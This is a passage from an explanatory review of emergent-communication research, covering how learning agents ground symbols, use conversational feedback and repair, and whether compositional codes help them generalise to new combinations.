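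Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, an idea from earlier work, didn't help. Eccles and colleagues point out that the most influential message for a given listener doesn't depend on what the speaker sees, so this reward gives the speaker no reason to send different messages about different digits.

### Symbols for one tunnel in four

The second, harder test used a maze with four tunnels, in which one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. Useful communication developed in 28% of runs with no extra loss, 64% with the listening loss, 84% with the signalling loss and 94% with both.

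In a typical successful run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. When it sent one symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel 75% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the finder's messages with that symbol, the collector reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. The symbol was linked to a place both when the finder sent it and when the collector acted on it, which is better evidence of grounding than reward alone.

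It also shows how weakly the losses constrain the code. The finder left its partner to search the other three tunnels alone, because the agents had settled on a code that was better than silence but far from the best. The losses don't specify what the messages should describe, and Eccles and colleagues say that most ways of satisfying either loss don't help with the task. They intended the losses only to get the agents using the channel, after which the agents were supposed to find a useful code through reward. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers instead of symbols.

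### Agents that describe what they see

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, removed half of the problem by not asking the speaker to learn from the task at all. Each agent has an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress data and then restore it. The agent's image network first turns its view into a list of features. The encoder compresses the features into a short string of discrete symbols, and the decoder tries to restore the features from the symbols. The autoencoder's loss is

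L = ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where φ is the original list and φ̂ is the restored one. The agent broadcasts the symbols, and the other agents learn by reinforcement learning how to act on them. The speaker in effect plays a reconstruction game with itself. Its messages depend on its view before anyone has learned to use them, so the listener has something to discover.

The researchers compared this method with three others in three games. In RedBlueDoors, two agents that can see only nearby squares must open a red door and then a blue one. In the CIFAR game, each agent sees a photograph from one of ten classes and must name the class of its partner's photograph. In FindGoal, three agents search a grid for the same square.

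| How agents learned to send messages | RedBlueDoors, average reward | CIFAR game, average reward | FindGoal, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.123 | 0.082 | 169 |
| Reward | 0.174 | 0.099 | 185 |
| Reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.729 | 0.142 | 158 |
| Autoencoder | 0.984 | 0.348 | 104 |

Messages learned from reward alone made little difference. The losses from Eccles and colleagues helped a lot in RedBlueDoors but only slightly in the CIFAR game. The autoencoder did best in all three tasks.

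Some of the gain in RedBlueDoors might have come from better vision, since learning to reconstruct its view also teaches an agent to see, and the agents without messages had no autoencoder. This can't explain the result in the CIFAR game, where messages are an agent's only source of information about its partner's photograph. In RedBlueDoors, one group of similar messages went with views in which the red door was open, and another with views that contained no door. Once the red door was open, the other agent's actions became much more predictable.

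Lin and colleagues then tried to improve the messages by adding a network on top of the autoencoder and training it with reward to choose them. Performance fell in RedBlueDoors and the CIFAR game and stayed about the same in FindGoal. They suspect that this brought back the joint exploration problem, in which the speaker's messages change while the listener is still learning to interpret them. If so, training with reward at that stage did harm by removing the stability that the autoencoder had provided.

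The average CIFAR score of 0.348 also shows that this method loses much of the class information, since the agents named only roughly a third of the classes correctly, compared with about a tenth for guessing. The autoencoder is not trained to preserve the difference between a cat and a dog unless that difference helps it reconstruct the features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their speakers report what they see indiscriminately, which may fail when agents need to be selective. For example, an agent in a large building with a small warning light might use most of its symbols to describe the walls.

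They mention a second limit, that all their agents had the same architecture and the same autoencoder loss. Because the agents trained separately, speakers could still use different grounded symbols for the same thing, and each listener had to learn its partners' codes. An agent that sees differently or compresses its view differently might be harder for the others to understand.

### A speaker that starts out consistent

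In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, the speaker learns from reward, but its messages are stable from the start. The speaker sees a five-by-five grid with coloured blocks and a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and sends one message. The listener doesn't see the goal and may need many steps to reach it. Some goals also require the listener to paint the blocks or bring them to a particular row.

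With an ordinary policy gradient, the speaker's choices are nearly random early in training, so the listener receives different messages in similar situations and can't learn what any of them mean. The new speaker instead places the goal and each possible message at points in the same space. It builds its message symbol by symbol, each time adding the symbol that brings the message closest to the goal. Similar goals therefore tend to get similar messages even before the positions mean anything. Training then moves the message closer to the goal if the listener succeeds and further away if it fails.

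For comparison, the researchers also gave listeners a fixed code, in which every task had its own random string of symbols that never changed.

| Goals | Different tasks | Policy gradient | Fixed random code | New speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one block of 3 colours | 3 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect one block of 8 colours | 8 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect 1–3 blocks of 8 colours | 24 | 26% | 100% | 99% |
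| Collect or paint 1–3 blocks of 3 colours | 18 | 13% | 35% | 90% |
| Collect, paint or bring 1–3 blocks of 3 colours | 27 | 5% | 22% | 85% |

A random code, with no structure, was enough for the first three rows, so much of the difficulty there must have come from the speaker's changing behaviour. The random code worked much less well in the last two rows. According to the paper, the listener could no longer decipher it once the tasks became more complex. The number of strings to remember can't be the whole reason, because listeners learned 24 strings perfectly when all the goals involved collecting, but did badly with 18 when some involved painting. Longer and more varied sequences of actions probably made it harder for the listener to work out which part of its behaviour had earned the reward.

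The new speaker's symbols also kept their meanings better. In one of its languages, "7, 6" was the usual message for one yellow block and "2, 6" for one red block, so 7 went with yellow, 2 with red and 6 with a single block. But there were exceptions in which the usual message was just one symbol: 8 for two blue blocks, 1 for three grey blocks and 9 for three blue blocks.

This method ties messages to what the listener has to do, unlike Lin and colleagues' autoencoder. Before learning to communicate, both agents practised the tasks alone with full knowledge of the goals, and the speaker kept the representation of goals it learned. It therefore learned which situations are similar by acting in them. This avoids wasting symbols on irrelevant parts of the view, but the speaker must be able to practise the task first.

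### When agents have different interests

So far, both agents have wanted the same thing. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied agents that had to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew its own value for each item but not its partner's. They took turns proposing a split, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. In some versions they could see each other's proposals. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only strings of symbols with no given meaning.

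Agents rewarded only for their own share got 75% of the highest possible joint value when they could exchange only symbols and 77% when they could exchange nothing. Their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. They reached 87% when they could exchange symbols and also see each other's proposals. The rules fix a proposal's meaning, because accepting it determines who gets what, so the agents didn't have to invent one.

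Prosocial agents, rewarded for the sum of both shares, reached 95% with no messages and 99% with symbols. Because this gain was small, Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' values from their messages and the list of items. It identified the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for self-interested pairs, compared with 20% without messages. The classifier learned almost nothing from the first agent's messages. The prosocial pairs had divided the work, so that the second agent announced its values and the first worked out the best split.

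Self-interested agents don't do this because an agent that admits it doesn't care for cherries lets its partner drive a harder bargain over the peppers. An agent therefore has reason to exaggerate, its partner has reason to ignore it, and the symbols never acquire a meaning. Cao and colleagues note that this agrees with game theory, which predicts that cheap talk breaks down once interests diverge far enough. They suspect that the one-off games made the problem worse, since an agent with no memory of earlier games can't punish a partner for lying. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports a similar failure among self-interested agents in another kind of game.

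The losses and autoencoders described above probably wouldn't solve this problem, because they help agents find a code that would benefit both. Eccles and colleagues warn that an agent with such biases could be easier to exploit when interests conflict.

Common interests don't guarantee a common language either. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one prosocial agent with a community of ten, five of them prosocial. In one version, pairs of prosocial agents used symbols to improve their results, but different partners used them differently. The correlations between their most frequent pairs of symbols ranged only from about −0.23 to 0.27.

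### How the task shapes what agents describe

Even in a cooperative game, the wrong candidates partly determine which messages are useful. Ben Zion and colleagues analysed a game in which the wrong candidates never belong to the target's category. The optimal speaker then uses the same message for all members of a category and different messages for different categories. If the target is a picture of a horse and the wrong candidates are also horses, "horse" is useless, and the speaker should send different messages for different horses. A harder game can therefore produce messages that carry less information about human categories.

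Harder scenes can also prevent communication from starting. In *Learning to Refer*, Künkele and Dobnik (2025) generated pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, size and colour. The speaker knew which object was the target, and the listener had to point to its position in the whole picture. Künkele and Dobnik trained the two agents together with Gumbel-softmax, varying the vocabulary and the maximum message length. They scored the listener by how much of its predicted probability fell on the target area.

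With one other object in the picture, random symbols from the speaker scored 62%. Of the 20 settings listed, 17 scored well above that, most of them over 90%. With four other objects, random symbols scored 50%, and only five settings reached about 80% or more. The third set of pictures had six to nine other objects, all with the target's shape and size, so only colour could identify the target. Communication succeeded in only two settings, which scored 64% and 68% against 42% for random symbols. Medium-sized vocabularies tended to work best on the harder pictures.

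The agents' networks could solve the colour task. When Künkele and Dobnik trained the speaker and listener separately on English descriptions, the speaker got the whole description of the target right 93% of the time and the listener scored 95%. Each network could learn its half of a known code, but together they rarely found a new one. This is the joint exploration problem again, even though the listener's error could flow back into the speaker. The learning curves also fit this explanation. Successful pairs stayed near the random score for a while and then improved abruptly, in two cases only after 70,000 games or more.

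These results show when agents transmit something useful, but not what their words mean. Künkele and Dobnik left it to later work to analyse whether particular symbols stood for particular colours or shapes.

### Collapse to a single message

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows that the order of tasks can matter as much as the tasks themselves. Capone trained a speaker that sees a few examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as rotating it or changing a colour, and sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32. The listener sees only these symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule. The rules combine up to three operations, and Capone tested the agents on three-step rules they had never met in any form.

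When training mixed rules of all lengths from the start, a speaker that learned only from reward ended up sending nearly the same message for every rule, and the pair solved 2.3% of new rules. When training began with single operations and added longer rules later, the pair solved 15.8%. According to Capone, the speaker never settles on a constant message in the second case because, with only a few dozen equally likely operations, such a message is clearly worse than an informative one.

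Pairs trained with an added signalling loss like that of Eccles and colleagues did about as well, solving 15.0% of new rules in mixed training. Pairs in which the listener's error flowed back to the speaker never collapsed in this way and solved 18–19% in any order, because the error indicates how the message should change, while reward indicates only whether the whole message worked.

More variety in the messages wasn't enough. One change to the reward doubled the number of distinct messages the speaker used for single operations, but about half of the operations still shared a single message, and the pair solved only 1.9% of new rules. Across 50 runs, success had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often one could identify the rule from the message. This correlation doesn't prove that missing information was the only problem.

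Capone also found that speakers did better if they learned to see before they learned to communicate. Speakers that learned to see only from the reward for their messages solved 1.7% of new rules, even when trained in stages. The 15.8% came from speakers whose image network had first learned, without labels, to recognise when two sets of examples followed the same rule. As with Lin and colleagues' agents, perception had its own training signal. But the network learned what examples of the same rule have in common rather than how to reconstruct everything in view, so it could discard much of each grid's detail.

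In a small pilot, Capone had two copies of a language model with half a billion parameters play the same game using symbols with no English meaning. Their code collapsed in all four runs with mixed training and all four with staged training, so starting with single operations didn't help there. With the signalling loss, seven of the eight saved versions Capone evaluated had informative codes. They solved 6–8% of new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control.

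Mixed training does not always cause collapse. With a second set of 17 operations, agents did about equally well in either order. Capone tried four ways to predict which sets of rules would cause trouble, and none worked: the number of operations, how easily the speaker confused them, how much partial credit one operation earned in place of another, and how much the message was worth to the listener.

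## Can feedback within a conversation ground words?

In most of these games, a speaker learns how the listener took its message only from the reward. In conversation, a listener can also ask a question, object or look puzzled halfway through a sentence. Such responses may be part of the reason people can agree on what new words mean without being limited to a tiny vocabulary or having their memory wiped. The agents in Task and Talk could ask about the object, but not about what a symbol meant.

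### How people check that they understand each other

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare joint activities such as conversation to a piano duet. The two pianists must play the same piece (coordination of content) and keep time with each other (coordination of process). Both kinds of coordination rely on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share and know they share. The partners update this common ground from moment to moment.

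On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", a fitting reply such as an answer to a question, or continued attention. The partners move on once both believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

If the evidence points to a problem, one partner starts a repair. Either partner may notice the problem and either may fix it, which gives four types of repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

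Suppose Anna and Ben have 16 blocks in front of them, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Anna asks for "the glim dax". Ben has never heard either word, but he knows the first names a colour and the second a shape. He holds up a red block and asks, "Glim?", which is a clarification request. Anna says no and taps a blue block, which is a repair. Ben says "okay", an acknowledgement, and hands her a blue circle. She shakes her head and traces the outline of a square, a second repair, and he gives her the blue square.

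At the start, Ben has 4 × 4 = 16 possible interpretations of the two words. Anna's "no" rules out red and leaves 12. Her tap on the blue block leaves 4, and her tracing of the square leaves 1. If Ben had instead handed over a red square and received a reward of 0, he would have ruled out only the combination of red and square, leaving 15 interpretations, and he would not have known which word he had got wrong.

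Anna learns from the exchange too. Ben's question shows her that "glim" is the problem, his "okay" shows that she can keep using it, and the blue circle shows that he has misunderstood "dax". A reward at the end of the game wouldn't let her tell these three cases apart.

But the exchange works only because Ben already understands "no", "okay" and pointing. Agents that start from nothing would also have to learn what their feedback symbols mean, possibly from the task reward alone.

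### Lemon's proposal

In *Conversational Grounding in Emergent Communication*, Lemon (2022) argued that the field should combine symbol grounding with conversational grounding, because conversation provides feedback on particular errors. *Conversational AI for multi-agent communication in Natural Language*, a survey of work at his laboratory, gives the example "no that is not red it's blue", a correction from which a system can learn what both colour words mean.

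Lemon thinks a lack of suitable data is a key factor holding this research back. Agents need examples in which partners' understanding diverges and they notice it and recover. According to the survey, existing datasets rarely contain such examples because they don't focus on partners with different goals or knowledge. The two exceptions it lists, Cups and MeetUp, are small. The laboratory's plans included conversations between two people and a robot in which, for instance, one person thinks the next meeting is in room 15 and the other thinks it's in room 17.

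More recorded dialogues may not be enough to teach a model when to ask for clarification. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) points out that a model trained on such recordings is like someone overhearing a conversation, and that these models have so far failed to learn when a person would ask. One likely reason is that a recording shows what people asked, but not what would have happened if they had not asked.

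Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) supplied some of the missing material in *Repairs in a Block World*. They collected dialogues about moving blocks in which the listener misunderstands an ambiguous instruction and the speaker corrects the mistake, as Anna did with the blue circle. A model can learn to use corrections from these dialogues. They don't show how partners settle on a new word, since both sides already speak English.

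### Games in which the listener can reply

In emergent communication, agents can produce their own dialogues, which avoids the shortage of data. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017) did this with images and written descriptions of mammals. One agent saw a picture, and the other had to find the matching description.

*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) extends the game to sounds and pictures. The sender transmits a string of zeros and ones. The receiver either guesses or sends back a string of its own, and the exchange continues until the receiver guesses or the maximum number of steps is reached.

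Evtimova and colleagues found that the receiver's predictions improved as the exchange went on, and that the length of conversations varied with the difficulty of the task. Longer strings helped the agents handle new cases. These findings concern success and efficiency, and leave open whether any string kept its meaning from one conversation to the next.

*The emergence of coordinative dialogue* (Bancerek and Zubek, 2023) tests directly whether replies help. A "child" agent senses six needs, such as hunger and thirst, which grow at different speeds. Only the "caregiver" agent can meet them, one per round, but it can't sense them. Each agent has three symbols, too few to give each need its own, and an episode lasts 20 rounds. The reward reflects the child's overall condition, so it doesn't show which need the caregiver neglected.

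The caregiver's replies made little difference when the child could send a symbol every round. When the child could send one only every other round, pairs with replies did better than pairs without them, and about as well as pairs in which the child sent one every round. The caregiver knows only what the child has told it about the child's needs, so its replies can't add outside information. Bancerek and Zubek conclude that the replies serve as extra memory for the pair.

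To see what the symbols did, the researchers measured how far one event determines another:

RS(X | Y) = 1 − H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here H is entropy, or unpredictability, as in the signalling loss. If a caregiver uses four actions equally often and the child's symbol narrows them down to two equally likely ones, RS is 0.5. In the trained pairs, the caregiver's actions depended strongly on the child's symbols and hardly at all on its own earlier symbols. When the child was silent every other round, the caregiver tended to choose its actions in pairs. It more often dealt with a fast-growing need in the round when the child sent a symbol and with a slow-growing one in the silent round that followed.

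The researchers call this a first step towards a concept of urgency, but no symbol stood for it. They accept that the code is hard to interpret, but argue that so are infants' early utterances, which get their meaning from their role in a familiar routine. This is a fair defence of the symbols as signals, but it means that the replies improved the pair's performance without giving the symbols meanings that would carry over to another situation.

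### Repair on a noisy channel

These agents had little to repair, because every message arrived intact. *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair* (Nikolaus, 2024) therefore added noise. The speaker describes one of 256 objects (four attributes with four values each) in ten symbols, each 0 or 1, and the listener chooses between that object and one other. The channel replaces some symbols with a noise marker, so the listener can tell that something is missing. In half the experiments, the listener also sends back a 0 or 1 after each symbol.

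Without noise, agents got almost every new object right, whether or not they had feedback. With noise, pairs with feedback did better at every level tested. Their advantage was largest when 70% of symbols were lost, which leaves an average of three out of ten. At that level, pairs with feedback and ten symbols did better than pairs with twenty symbols and no feedback. Feedback also helped when the noise swapped symbols instead of marking them as lost, although this was harder. At the 70% level, average accuracy was 0.70 with swapped symbols, compared with 0.89 with lost ones. Feedback helped in a version with objects in photographs too.

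Nikolaus found practically no correlation between the listener's feedback and the noise, although the obvious use for the feedback would be to report missing symbols. Early in the message, the listener tended to repeat the symbol it had just received. Its feedback also varied with the properties of the two candidates, only one of which the speaker could see. If both candidates are red, for example, it would help the speaker to know that describing the colour is pointless. Nikolaus also trained listeners to use feedback only to report missing symbols. These pairs did better than pairs without feedback, but worse than pairs that had developed their own use for it.

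Feedback didn't make the language more regular. Topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages, was lower with feedback in most settings. Nikolaus suggests that the meaning of a symbol came to depend on the exchange around it, and compares these agents with the ones in Task and Talk that kept their memories.

However, a low topographic similarity score doesn't prove that the symbols were inconsistent. In the memoryless version of Task and Talk, a reply was consistent only when taken together with its question. Topographic similarity covers only the speaker's messages, so it would miss this kind of consistency. The experiment shows that feedback raised success, but it didn't test whether the symbols kept their meanings relative to the feedback.

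Agents can also protect themselves against noise without feedback during the conversation. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained a speaker to describe photographs in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The channel masked some of the symbols the speaker sent. The speaker never found out which ones, only whether the listener had chosen the correct photograph. It learned to build in redundancy, so that part of a message was enough to identify the photograph.

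The speaker had room for this because five symbols from a vocabulary of 20 allow 3.2 million combinations, and there were only about a million photographs. The trained agents also coped with other noise levels, including none. Vital and colleagues object that in Nikolaus's game the listener interrupts after every symbol with a single bit, which is unlike taking turns in a conversation. Their own agents can't take turns at all, so neither experiment tests a listener that hears a whole message and then asks about part of it.

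### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Repair begins when someone notices a problem, but *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can misunderstand each other permanently without any problem to notice. In its setup, a sender sees a red or green light, and a receiver in another room opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action, which the agents aren't told. Both agents see the signal and the reward, but the sender can't see the receiver's action. The agents take turns in the two roles.

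Suppose the switch should be open for red and closed for green. Agent 1 sends A for red, and agent 2 learns to open the switch when it receives A. When they change roles, agent 2 sends B for red, and agent 1 learns to open the switch when it receives B. They always succeed, but if agent 1 received A, its own signal for red, it would close the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues measured how often the sender would have acted as the receiver did on the same signal. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds before the partners changed and 10,000 after.

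| Agents at first | Average reward (maximum 1) | Sender would have done the same | Change of partners | Average reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all playing each other | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with two kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | Those two start to play | 0.71 |

The 49% figure averages very different pairs. In about 40% of runs, the two agents always interpreted the signals the same way, and in another 40% they never did.

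The three-agent groups succeed because of the rules of the game. An agent's response depends only on the signal, not on who sent it. Agent 2 must understand both agent 1 and agent 3, so those two have to use the same signals. Agent 3 must understand agents 1 and 2, so those two must also use the same signals. All three therefore send the same signals, and an agent that understands the others would also understand itself. If agents 1 and 2 never play each other, agent 3's signals can differ from theirs.

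In Clark and Brennan's terms, the sender has no evidence of how the receiver interpreted its signal. Letting the receiver reply doesn't necessarily solve this. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's fruit and tools game, agents held two-way conversations but still developed a separate code for each direction. In the switch game, agents came to share meanings because they had a third partner, and they needed no feedback beyond the reward.

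### What people carry over to new things

Experiments with people suggest that repair shapes the words they settle on. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) altered a text chat so that when someone revised a message before sending it, the partner saw the revision as a spoken-style correction, such as "On the top square umm I meant row." People who received these corrections used more abstract and systematic descriptions but did worse at the task. Mills and Redeker think these participants put more effort into working out what had gone wrong. Feedback had the opposite effects on Nikolaus's agents, raising their success and making their messages less regular.

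A word that two people agree on might work only as a name for one thing, like Blackie for a black dog. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* with 151 pairs of people and a large collection of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. The figures came in groups of three that looked alike, and the partners discussed only one figure from each group.

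The experiment had three phases. First, each person described 20 figures alone. The partners then played 30 rounds of a referential game with ten other figures, chatting freely and swapping roles. After each round, both partners learned whether the listener had chosen correctly. Five of these ten figures were the target five times each, and the other five only once each. Finally, the partners described the original 20 figures to each other, with one message per figure, no replies and no feedback.

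In the game, people became faster and more accurate with the repeated figures and used fewer words for them. To find out whether this had affected how partners described the figures they hadn't discussed, Ji and colleagues used a language model to score the similarity of their descriptions. Between the first phase and the last, the similarity rose by a small but statistically clear 0.03, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. One of the ten groups consisted of three identical figures, which may account for part of the rise.

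The evidence that repetition caused the rise is weaker. Descriptions seem to have converged more for figures resembling a repeated target than for those resembling a target used once. A Bayes factor of 15.5 favours a difference, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The published estimate of 0.01 also lies outside that interval (−0.01 to 0.00), so one of the signs is probably wrong.

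People also carried more of their wording over to figures that more closely resembled ones they had discussed, and this effect rose more steeply as the resemblance increased. This suggests that an agreed description covers a region of similar things, as a colour word covered a region of colour space for Steels's robots. For example, after two people settle on "man" for one figure, both become a little more likely to see a man in the next.

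An agent with a codebook couldn't do this, because its entry for one object gives it no information about a similar one. But Ji and colleagues' participants already spoke English and knew what men look like, so they were extending old meanings rather than creating new ones. Every pair could also chat and received feedback during the game, so the study can't show how much either contributed.

### Feedback or restrictions?

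None of these experiments tested whether feedback can replace the restrictions that produced consistent words in Task and Talk. Nikolaus's agents had two symbols and Bancerek and Zubek's had three, so the researchers added feedback to vocabularies that were already tiny. With a larger vocabulary, feedback could even make words less consistent, because a reply channel gives agents more ways to encode the same information.

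A direct test could start from the version of Task and Talk with 64 symbols, in which the agents built a codebook. Some pairs would get an extra channel for questioning and correcting each other's symbols, and others would not. Researchers would compare both groups with the memoryless pairs that had only four answers, to see whether individual symbols kept their meanings with new objects and new partners. Without this comparison, there is no basis for claiming that feedback makes regularisation unnecessary.

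## Do agents need a compositional language to describe new combinations?

Some agents describe new combinations almost perfectly in codes that are barely compositional by the usual measures. Many researchers look for compositional codes in large part because they expect agents to handle new combinations as people do. Someone who knows the words "red" and "square" can describe a red square the first time they see one.

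Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar concepts correctly. Suglia and colleagues argue that it depends on grounding. For example, Harnad's description of a zebra as a horse with stripes would not help someone who didn't know what stripes were.

The speaker and listener need a shared rule for combining words as well as grounded words. Without one, someone who hears only "horse, stripes" might look for a horse behind a striped fence. In code A from the world of four objects, colour comes first and shape second, so 01 is a red square. A listener that knew what the digits meant but expected the shape first would take 01 for a blue circle.

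Agents can learn words and the rule for combining them at different times. In *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), agents first develop a codebook of basic concepts, then use it to describe new images in phrases. In some cases, they managed the second step without further training.

### Measuring how compositional a code is

The most common measure is topographic similarity. It rests on the idea that in a compositional code, similar objects get similar messages, because they share parts. One takes every pair of objects, counts how many attributes differ, counts how many symbols one must change to turn one message into the other, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Here are the distances for codes A and B:

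| Pair | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ in code A | Symbols that differ in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For code A the lists are identical, so the correlation is 1. Because there are only two different distances, the rank correlation for code B equals the ordinary one:

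ρ = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² · Σ(e − ē)²] = (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5

where d is the distance between two objects, e is the distance between their messages, and d̄ and ē are the averages, both 4/3. Both codes earn full reward. In fact, all 8 compositional codes in this world score 1 and the other 16 perfect codes score −0.5, including the one that sends 00, 11, 10 and 01 for the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square.

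A score of −0.5 seems harsh for code B, whose first symbol is a perfectly good word for colour. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a measure that looks at each place in the message separately. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is

posdis = (1/L) · Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

where L is the message length, I(sⱼ; a₁) is the information that the symbol in place j carries about the attribute it tells us most about, I(sⱼ; a₂) is the same for the runner-up, and H(sⱼ) is the symbol's entropy. Code A scores 1. Code B scores 0.5, because its first symbol is only about colour and its second, taken alone, tells us nothing about either attribute.

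Their other new measure, bosdis, ignores order and counts how often each symbol occurs, which suits phrases like "cats and dogs". Code B scores 1/3 on bosdis, but code A scores 0 because a message with a single 1 could mean a red square or a blue circle. So a low score may mean only that a code is compositional in a way the measure doesn't detect.

### Variety in training

Chaabouni and colleagues trained speakers to describe objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The listener had to name every value from the message alone. They held back 10% of the objects for testing and counted only pairs of agents that got more than 99.9% of the training objects right.

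Success with new objects depended heavily on the size of the world (rank correlation 0.86). When objects had two attributes of 10 values each, the agents got almost none of the new objects right, but with 100 values each they got almost all of them right. In the larger world, each value appears in training with about 90 values of the other attribute, so the agents have much more evidence that the two attributes vary independently.

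The researchers drew 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes to separate the effect of variety from that of the number of examples. Accuracy on new objects was 92.7% when the 10,000 objects made up the whole world, 66.7% when they made up about half of it and 22.8% when they made up a quarter. This doesn't fully isolate variety, because with twice as many values and the same number of objects, the agents also see each value half as often, about 45 times instead of 90.

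Still, findings from small worlds may not hold in larger ones. The held-out scores in Task and Talk came from a world of 64 objects, and Chaabouni and colleagues saw good generalisation only in worlds of 625 or more. They also found that having far more possible messages than objects did no harm. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports a similar result for standard neural networks outside emergent communication. These networks learned to handle new combinations when the researchers increased data and model size, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible tasks.

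Compositionality, by contrast, seemed hardly to matter. Chaabouni and colleagues correlated accuracy on new objects with their three measures of compositionality in each of 141 settings and found a significant correlation (p < 0.01) in only four, about as many as chance would produce with three measures per setting. However, with ten runs or fewer, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

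Evidence from individual languages is more persuasive. In a world with two attributes of 100 values each, languages with more than 98% accuracy on new objects had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

One language with a posdis of 0.70 shows how this can work. Its messages used three symbols to describe two attributes, which we can call colour and shape. When the researchers scrambled everything but the last symbol, the listener still got 89% of the colours right. With only the middle symbol intact, it got 68% of the shapes right. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but combined with the last symbol it let the listener identify the colour every time, and combined with the middle symbol, the shape every time. It seems to have resolved whatever the other two left ambiguous, much as context shows which kind of bank someone means. In another language,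 which had a posdis of 0.05 but generalised just as well, no symbol alone let the listener name either attribute more than 8% of the time.

The researchers found that 90% of languages with a posdis above 0.5 reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects. They concluded that this kind of compositionality is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. Only 11% of languages with a topographic similarity above 0.5 reached the same accuracy, so topographic similarity is a poor guide to whether agents will handle new objects.

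### Languages built by hand

Comparing languages that happen to emerge leaves open what causes what. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, therefore wrote the languages themselves and trained only the listener. Each input was a pair of numbers with 31 possible values each. The compositional language sent the two numbers as they were. The entangled one sent

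m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31 and m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31

where "mod 31" means that the count starts again at 0 after 30. If the numbers are a football score of 3–1, the compositional message is "3, 1" and the entangled one is "2, 4", the winning margin and the total number of goals. The two languages use exactly the same set of messages.

The table gives accuracy on new pairs and, in brackets, the number of passes through the training data that the listener needed to learn them perfectly. The results are for an LSTM network. A second type of network showed the same pattern.

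| What the listener had to output | Compositional language | Entangled language |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 97% (5) | 8% (20) |
| Their difference and sum, mod 31 | 6% (20) | 97% (6) |
| Another arithmetic mixture of the two | 0% (30) | 0% (27) |

Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional language has no special value independent of the task. For a 3–1 score, a bookmaker who settles bets on margins and totals would find "2, 4" more useful than "3, 1". In another experiment, listeners located points on a plane about equally well whether the messages gave ordinary coordinates or coordinates on a grid turned by 45 degrees.

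But the table also supports the ordinary intuition that compositionality helps. In both cases with 97% accuracy, each symbol corresponds to one part of the answer. For the usual task of naming an object's attributes, that means one symbol per attribute, and the listener did very badly with anything else. The experiment shows that compositionality has to match what the listener needs, not that it doesn't help.

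### A value the agents had barely seen

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected that random test sets are too easy. If an agent has seen red with 90 shapes, a 91st isn't much of a challenge. They repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but included the value 0 in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They then tested the agents on the other 196 pairs containing 0.

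They compared the original networks with ones that use a modified form of attention, a mechanism for focusing on particular parts of a sequence. This modified form had done well on other tests of generalisation. They ran each version 20 times.

| Networks | New pairs of common values | New pairs with the rare value | Posdis | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
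| Modified | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.83 |

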